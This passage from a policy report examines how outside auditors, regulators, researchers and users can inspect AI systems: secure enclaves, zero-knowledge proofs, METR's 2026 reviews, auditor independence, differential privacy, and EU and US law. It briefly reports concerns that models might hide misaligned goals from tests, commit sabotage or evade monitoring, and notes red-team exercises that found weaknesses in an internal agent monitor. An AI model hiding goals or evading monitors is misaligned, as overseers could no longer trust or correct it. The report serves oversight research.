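If x has 5,120 numbers, as in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an auditor who received x and y for 5,120 independent inputs could solve for every weight in W. The driver in the lamp example worked out the hidden score the same way. To keep W secret, the company would have to return summaries, such as a probe's accuracy, or limit how many exact values it gives out.

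The auditor has to trust that the company ran the right instructions on the right model. The auditor could detect a faulty tool by sending the same instructions for an open model, whose activations the auditor can calculate independently. But the company could still answer honestly about the open model and dishonestly about its own.

A *secure enclave* removes some of this trust. It is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read. An audit inside one could work as follows:

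1. The company and the auditor agree on a program and on which results it will release.
2. The processor loads the program, calculates its hash, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
3. Both sides check the signature and the hash.
4. The company sends in its encrypted weights and the auditor sends in encrypted tests.
5. The program runs the tests and releases only the agreed results.

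The signature shows which program ran. The auditor never sees the weights, and the company never sees the tests, so it cannot train a model to pass them. Both still have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the agreed program, which might leak more than they intended. The auditor also has no proof yet that the company loaded the same model its users get. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried such a system on Nvidia chips, but only with small models that were not in public use.

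### Proving which model is in use

To show that the model in use is the one that was audited, the company can publish a hash of the audited weights. Each machine that serves users then runs the model in an enclave and signs a statement that it has loaded weights with that hash. This proves that the weights match if the chips are sound and the auditor can check every one of these machines.

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a mathematical proof that an answer came from running the weights with the published hash on a given input. It reveals nothing else about the weights and does not depend on trusted chips. Producing one takes far more computation than producing the answer, so a company could realistically prove only a sample of its answers. It would have to commit to all of them before learning which ones the auditor would check. If it had secretly used another model for 1% of requests, 300 random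 checks would then expose it about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰).

At level 2, Brundage and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, in which auditors compare statistical patterns in the answers of the audited and deployed models. This could detect that a company had substituted a different model, but would probably miss behavior that appears only in response to a rare trigger.

None of these methods shows that a model is safe, and each covers only what the company included in the hash. A company could include the system prompt and filters as well as the weights. A chatbot's memory is harder to cover because it differs between users and changes as they talk. Auditors could verify the program that reads and writes the memory. They would still need a test on real accounts, like the Princeton study of ChatGPT's election answers, to learn how one person's memory changes the answers.

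### What METR could see and publish

METR had confidential access in 2026 without using most of this technology. In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. Anthropic gave METR five passages it had removed from the public version and answered more than two dozen questions. METR agreed with the overall conclusion, but was uncertain about Anthropic's claim that the model could not hide misaligned goals from its tests. Anthropic had the right to veto the review. The only redaction was one minor point, which METR reworded to reveal less about the model's training.

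In May, METR used private access to reveal a mistake in a public claim by Anthropic. Anthropic had argued, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees, that its models could not yet automate research. It reported that none of them believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, which concerned doing an entry-level researcher's job. Five had first answered differently, and Anthropic had followed up with each of them. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) disclosed that one of the five had never directly said that the model fell short. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report. It agreed with Anthropic's conclusion on other grounds but considered the published evidence inadequate. METR received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it could not check for itself whether employees had felt pressure to change their answers.

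In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, with access to the model's raw chain of thought. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the evaluation. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of their review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". METR also could not check whether later models might learn to evade OpenAI's monitoring, because that would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

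METR had much deeper access at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). It saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers speed up.

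The missing evidence included METR's analysis of what might slow progress, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR had seen no major obstacles to progress over the next 12 months but said it was not confident in this conclusion. Readers cannot examine the evidence for this finding, which is one of the report's least certain. Even METR knew the unreleased models only by codenames created for it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. This probably made it harder to match the models to other company records.

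In March, METR could say that the redacted information had little influence on its conclusions. By November, the evidence that Anthropic had removed was central to METR's conclusions. Deeper access gave METR a better basis for its judgement, but the public had to rely more on METR.

Access to working systems can reveal problems that documents would not. METR's *Updates* describes one employee who spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. A similar three-week exercise at OpenAI in October also revealed new vulnerabilities.

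### Choosing and paying the auditor

A company that chooses its own auditor can shop for a favourable one. Suppose half of all chatbots are safe, and an audit clears 90% of the safe ones and 30% of the unsafe ones. A chatbot that passes then has a 75% chance of being safe. If every company can hire three auditors whose mistakes are unrelated, and publish only a favourable report, 99.9% of safe chatbots and 66% of unsafe ones will get one. A chatbot with a favourable report then has only a 60% chance of being safe.

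A veto causes a different problem, because the public cannot tell a suppressed audit from one that never took place. Anthropic reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the two spring reviews, that they were under way, so people could have noticed a missing review if Anthropic had vetoed one. METR wants companies to give up the general veto and keep only the right to redact, but the November report shows that redaction alone can remove most of the key evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at level 3, an oversight body read the unredacted report and inspect the audit itself, so that the public would not depend on a single auditor's word.

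OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results. An auditor that accepts might still go easy on a company in the hope of being hired again. Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard contracts, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and AI companies. From level 3, the money would have to come from somebody other than the audited company.

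METR accepts no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Donors committed about $71 million to it in the six months to August 2026, so an auditor can apparently raise substantial sums without charging the companies it audits. But METR does use free computing credits from AI companies, in amounts large enough that attackers who stole one of its access keys used about $600,000 worth in three weeks (METR, 2026).

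Even an unpaid auditor needs companies to keep inviting it. Confidentiality also limits what its staff can tell the public about companies that refuse it access. In a post on protecting confidential information, METR (2026) says it warns employees that merely confirming METR *lacks* access to something can reveal a secret. METR wants independent researchers to lead or thoroughly review investigations of serious incidents, with permission to run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

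### Researchers whom nobody invited

Researchers can study a system without an invitation. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of DeepSeek and Qwen models that METR did without the developers' involvement. Those models have downloadable weights, but an uninvited researcher usually needs an ordinary customer account to test a closed model, and useful tests may break the customer rules. Common Sense Media's testers, for example, posed as young teenagers. A company could close such accounts or threaten to sue, and researchers who probe a system's security may also risk prosecution under computer-crime laws.

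A *safe harbour* is a promise or law that protects researchers who follow agreed rules. Brundage and colleagues recommend safe harbours for good-faith research, provided researchers follow established best practices and remain liable for harm outside those limits. A company's promise not to sue would not be enough if the company could still close a researcher's account halfway through a study. Its promise also cannot bind prosecutors, or users whose private data a researcher exposes.

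METR has benefited from an uninvited researcher. In 2026 it accidentally put some sensitive model outputs in a database behind a public website, and a bug made them reachable in principle. An independent security researcher found the bug and reported it privately. METR took the service offline and paid a reward. It believes nobody accessed the data.

### Auditing private conversations

Most of these safeguards protect companies. The simplified list of data types in METR's security post covers model outputs, access keys and company secrets, but does not mention users' conversations. The risks that Hurel and colleagues list are mainly about models and credentials. A company cannot undo the leak of a conversation about somebody's illness or marriage the way it can cancel a stolen key.

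Auditors of systems that hold intimate data should start with invented conversations, then use ones that people have agreed to donate. Donated conversations are more realistic, but people in distress may be less likely to volunteer theirs. For questions that require the full logs, the auditor could submit a program to run on them in a secure enclave and receive only totals.

Totals can still expose individuals. If 1,350 users show signs of distress, and the total without one particular person is 1,349, that person is one of them. *Differential privacy* prevents this by adding random noise to each total. A common version uses noise with an average size of b, and limits how much one person can change the probability of any published result:

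probability with the person ≤ e^(1/b) × probability without the person

With b = 10, including one person can raise the probability of a given result by at most about 11%. The noise changes a total of 1,350 by less than 1% on average. But if the auditor asks 20 such questions about the same people, including one person can make a given set of answers up to about 7.4 times as likely, so the auditor must ask fewer questions or add more noise.

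The noise also hides small groups, which may matter most. An average error of 10 makes little difference in a count of 1,350 users, but it is half of a group of 20. If a chatbot manipulates only a few very lonely people, the noise that keeps them anonymous could also hide the manipulation. Auditors could look for it by testing the chatbot with invented lonely users, or ask some of the people affected for permission to examine their conversations.

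An auditor's tools can also create new sensitive data. Running a probe for susceptibility to persuasion on real conversations would produce a list of easily persuaded people, which fraudsters would want. These readings should stay inside the enclave, and the program should delete them once it has calculated the totals.

Some checks, such as those of OpenAI's distress estimates, would still require clinicians to read conversations. They could work in a supervised room, with names removed and no way to copy text. They would also need a rule, agreed in advance, for what to do when a conversation suggests that somebody is in immediate danger. Contacting that person would reveal that a stranger had read their conversation, but doing nothing could result in a death.

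## What does the law let regulators, researchers and users see?

Whether or not a company agrees, EU law lets users demand a copy of the data it stores about them, lets approved researchers request data from the largest online platforms, and lets the European Commission demand a general-purpose model's weights. American laws mostly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. Regulators usually have a right to see much more of a system than the people it monitors do.

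### Being told that a system reads emotions

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required businesses and public bodies that use an emotion recognition system (*deployers*, in the Act's terms) to tell the people exposed to it that it is operating. The notice must be clear and come no later than the first exposure, according to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 50*. Systems that the law permits for detecting or investigating crimes are exempt. The notice can be a written sign, an icon or a spoken announcement, as the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency* explains, and deployers must also give it when they analyse a recording later.

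The notice does not have to explain what the system is for, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. A shop could therefore put up an icon showing that its cameras read emotions. Customers would not learn from it whether the software had labelled them angry, or whether the shop sends a guard after people with that label. Deployers that give no notice risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

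The duty also covers fewer systems than its name suggests. The Act's definition, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), includes only systems meant to infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, meaning data about a person's body or behaviour such as facial images. A call centre therefore has to tell customers if it analyses their tone of voice to detect that they are upset, but not if its chatbot infers the same mood from a typed complaint. The Act's recitals also exclude physical states such as fatigue, so the duty does not cover a car's sleepiness warning.

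### Where emotion recognition is banned

The AI Act prohibits systems that infer emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 5*). Telling people about such a system does not exempt it from the ban, which has applied since February 2025. Authorities have been able to enforce the ban since 2 August 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

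A system that detects panic in a crane operator might qualify for the safety exception, but one that scores call-centre staff on their cheerfulness would not. The Commission's guidelines also apply the ban to job applicants, so an employer could not use software to judge from a candidate's face whether they were nervous. The guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, so it does not cover software that searches employees' emails for signs of frustration, although data protection law still applies.

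The ban applies however accurate the software is, so a regulator can enforce it without settling whether faces reveal feelings. But it gives employees no way to inspect their employer's software, so someone who suspects that a video-meeting tool is scoring their mood has to persuade an authority to investigate.

### Demanding a copy of one's data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets people ask an organisation what personal data it has about them. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, summarises the rules in *Right of access* (2025). The organisation must supply the actual data, whatever their type or source, not just a summary. It has one month, or up to three for a complex request, and the first copy is free.

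This right appears to cover what a company has worked out about a person as well as what the person told it. A Mondaq summary of an earlier draft of the EDPB's guidelines says it includes data observed from someone's use of a service and data derived from other data. In one EDPB example, browser cookies link a man to an advertising profile. If the company can identify him well enough to show him targeted adverts, it should also be able to identify him well enough to give him his data. However, Custers and Vrabec (2024), in *Tell me something new*, a study of inferred data and profiles, caution that for many GDPR rights it is not entirely clear how they should work in practice.

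The GDPR also gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a fully automated decision about them that has legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025).

An Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached the score, the company said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The Austrian court handling her case thought this information was wrong, because it suggested that she was creditworthy.

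The Court of Justice ruled that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. A formula or algorithm is not enough, because most people could not understand it. It might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, for example that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for two more years.

This kind of explanation is useful to someone who wants to challenge a decision, but it shows only how the output changes with an input, and the company chooses which example to give. Access to the underlying data lets the person check the explanation. The Court said that the woman could use her right of access to obtain the credit profile the operator had relied on, and that Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain any difference between this profile and the result it had given her. Without the profile,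 she could not have known whether the explanation was unfaithful, as some chains of thought are.

Companies cannot refuse such requests just by calling the information a trade secret. They must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The court's ruling also prevents Austria from applying a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

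### Could users obtain what a chatbot has inferred about them?

Users can obtain at least some of the inferences that a chatbot has written down. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses data that 80 ChatGPT users requested under the GDPR and donated to research. The data included 2,050 entries from ChatGPT's memory, belonging to 65 of the users. One entry describes a user's fear of failure, particularly when making major career decisions.

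ChatGPT created 96% of these memories without a detected request from the user. The researchers identified requests by searching for words such as "remember" and "store", so they may have missed requests phrased differently. GPT-4o classified 52% of the memories as containing psychological information, such as emotions, beliefs or intentions. It also found health information in the memories of 35% of users, although OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless asked. GPT-4o's figures are approximate, since it agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time on which memories contained personal or sensitive data.

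Users could probably also request ChatGPT's prediction of their age. If OpenAI stores the confidence of the prediction and the signals behind it, which the settings page does not show, those are also data about the user. A right to an explanation is less certain, because an adult stuck in the teen version would have to show that the restriction affects them significantly. A chatbot that left out direct flights because it had inferred that the user was poor would probably not have made a "decision" in the legal sense.

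Inferences that exist only in a model's activations are much harder to obtain, because the provider normally has no reason to keep them. The EDPB says the copy should be complete and accurate at the time of the request, but by then these inferences are usually gone. Under the GDPR's recitals, companies should not keep data solely to answer possible requests.

A provider could often recreate the activations by running the saved conversation through the same model with the same hidden prompt. But to tell the user that the model had treated them as elderly, the provider would have to train a probe and use it to create new data, which the right of access probably does not require. If a company had already run such a probe on its users and stored the readings, users could ask for them. A company that examines its model's inferences may therefore owe its users more information than one that does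 not.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a model's weights are personal data. *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025) reports that the Hamburg and Danish data protection authorities think they are not, because the weights record statistical relationships between tokens. This dispute is mainly about people who appear in the training data, and less about what a model infers during a chat. Even if the weights did count as personal data, *Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) finds it unclear how a provider could answer an access request. It suggests prompting the model and presenting the answers as approximations, but those answers would have all the problems of self-reports.

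In a 2024 complaint described in Verdict's *ChatGPT hit with GDPR complaint*, a public figure said that OpenAI had answered his access request with only his account data, and nothing ChatGPT had learned about him in training. The right of access could also become narrower. Data protection authorities have objected that proposed changes to the definition of personal data would reduce people's protection, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Gen AI drives surge in data complaints*.

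### What researchers can request from platforms

One person's data cannot show whether a company treats lonely users differently from others. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a way to study many users at once, but only on very large platforms and search engines. The Commission designates these once they have about 45 million monthly users in the EU. A chatbot is covered only if it is designated itself or is part of a designated service.

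Researchers can use this access to study what the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) call systemic risks in the EU. To become *vetted researchers*, they must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show they can keep the data secure, and make their results freely available. The national regulator responsible for the platform decides whether they qualify. For most large platforms, that is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán.

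Vetted researchers can request non-public data such as personalised recommendation histories and internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute's *Weizenbaum Policy Paper 14*. The detailed rules also mention the results of a platform's A/B tests, in which it shows different versions of a feature to randomly chosen users. These results could be especially valuable because few outsiders can recruit enough people to detect small effects. But researchers would learn about influence on opinions only if the platform had measured it, and most tests probably measure clicks and time spent.

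Platforms can ask the regulator to change a request if it would endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. The examples above don't suggest that researchers could probe or steer a platform's models, though internal documents might show what a model predicts about users.

Researchers' access to platform data has been slow to start. The European Commission (2025) adopted the detailed rules in July 2025, and national regulators began assessing the first applications on 29 October, according to Medienrat (2025), a Belgian media regulator. Almost seven months later, the Commission was still meeting platforms to help launch the first data requests (European Commission, *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers*, 2026). *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) found that legal, technical and organisational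 barriers still hindered research.

Researchers can request publicly accessible data, such as public posts, directly from platforms, separately from the vetting process. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* tells them to check whether such data would be enough before they apply for vetting. According to the Weizenbaum Institute, researchers who requested these data in the first year met inconsistent forms, delays and poor-quality data. Under national vetting, the platform doesn't make the first decision on a request, but it still has to deliver the data.

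### Human oversight from 2027

*Article 14* of the AI Act, on human oversight, concerns the people a deployer assigns to supervise a *high-risk* system. High-risk systems include many used in hiring, education and credit assessment, as well as emotion recognition systems that the Act does not ban. The provider must enable supervisors to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. Supervisors must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

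Sarter and Woods's pilots could have used many of these things, but the article does not explicitly require access to a system's internal state. It mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account, "as appropriate and proportionate". A provider could perhaps comply by supplying clear instructions, a confidence score and a stop button. Laux and Ruschemeier also point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between providers and deployers.

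None of this applies yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Cars are largely exempt even then, because the AI Act leaves them to vehicle safety law, so Article 14 doesn't help a driver find out why a car's monitoring system flagged them as sleepy.

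People affected by a high-risk system have a separate right to an explanation under the European Commission's *Article 86*. The deployer must explain the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. Unlike the GDPR right in the Dun & Bradstreet case, it can apply even when a person made the final decision using the system's output. The right will probably be of little use until the rules on high-risk systems take effect.

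### When the Commission can open up a model

The European Commission has the strongest access. Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose AI model, such as those behind chatbots, if documents are not enough to establish whether the provider has complied with the Act. It can also investigate systemic risks from the most capable models, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts for this work and fine a provider that refuses access.

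*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, specifies what the European Commission can demand, including a model's weights, its source code, the computers that run it, and permission to "inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model". This permission covers probing and steering, so an expert working for the Commission could repeat Anthropic's emotion experiments on Claude.

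The regulation also addresses two weaknesses of voluntary audits. The Commission can order a provider to switch off logging of the Commission's tests where this is necessary to protect the evaluation, so the provider cannot easily train its next model to pass them. The Commission, not the provider, also chooses the experts. When it judges their independence, it must consider any contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, who gained their experience by working with these companies.

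This power covers only general-purpose models and the purposes in Article 92, so the Commission could not use it to examine a separate classifier that reads drivers' faces. Users cannot order an evaluation. The experts must keep sensitive information confidential, and the regulation does not require the Commission to publish their findings. The public would have to trust the Commission, much as it had to trust METR when Anthropic removed the key evidence from METR's report.

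### Outside evaluators under the EU's code

The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) requires more regular outside evaluation, but signing it is voluntary. Companies that follow it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. Its safety chapter covers the most capable models and names four systemic risks that signatories must always assess. One is harmful manipulation, which includes changing people's beliefs or behaviour through personalised targeting.

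Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test such models. A signatory can skip the outside tests if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe. It can also skip them if it searched early for suitable evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty in its risk assessment.

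After release, signatories must give some outside evaluators free access to the model, to a version with the fewest safeguards, and to the chain of thought where there is one. An evaluator could check a chatbot's chain of thought for a plan to manipulate someone. The hint tests suggest the evaluator would be less likely to find a simple inference there, such as that the user is lonely.

### State laws and the dispute over evaluators in the United States

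California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers of frontier models must publish how they manage catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law protects employees who report certain dangers, so regulators may learn of problems that a company's documents leave out. But it does not require a company to hire an outside evaluator or give one access to its models.

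SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A chatbot that gave slightly worse advice to millions of lonely users would not meet that definition. New York's RAISE Act, effective 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach and requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act has not become law.

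Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stronger federal rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). His proposal would require frontier companies to accept outside testing and evaluators working inside their laboratories, and would let the government block risky training. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", which usually means that companies have shaped regulation to serve their own interests.

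This suspicion has some basis. Large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones, and Anthropic had already hosted METR for 11 weeks, so mandatory evaluators would require less change there than at a company that had never admitted one. But a rule can benefit a company without being bad for the public, and evaluators would also see things that Anthropic might prefer to hide. The risk of capture depends largely on who appoints the evaluators and who can block their findings. If the companies kept both powers, a mandatory system would have many of the same problems as voluntary audits.

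| Law or code | Who benefits | What it lets them see | Does it reach a model's internal state? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | People exposed to biometric emotion recognition | Notice that the system is operating | No |
| AI Act, Article 5 | Workers, job applicants and students | Nothing; it bans most biometric emotion recognition | No |
| GDPR | People whose data an organisation holds | Stored data, probably including inferences; explanations of significant automated decisions | Only what the organisation has stored; in practice, not momentary activations |
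| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | Non-public platform data and internal documents | Perhaps stored predictions; probably not activations |
| AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | People assigned to supervise high-risk systems | Information needed to monitor, interpret and override the system | Not explicitly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People affected by decisions based on high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | No |
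| AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission and its experts | Anything needed for the evaluation, including weights and source code | Yes, including permission to alter it |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (voluntary) | Independent evaluators | The model, a version with the fewest safeguards, and any chain of thought | At least the chain of thought |
| California's SB 53 | The public and state officials | Safety policies and risk summaries; incident reports for officials | No |
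| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The public and state officials | Safety policies; incident reports for officials | No |
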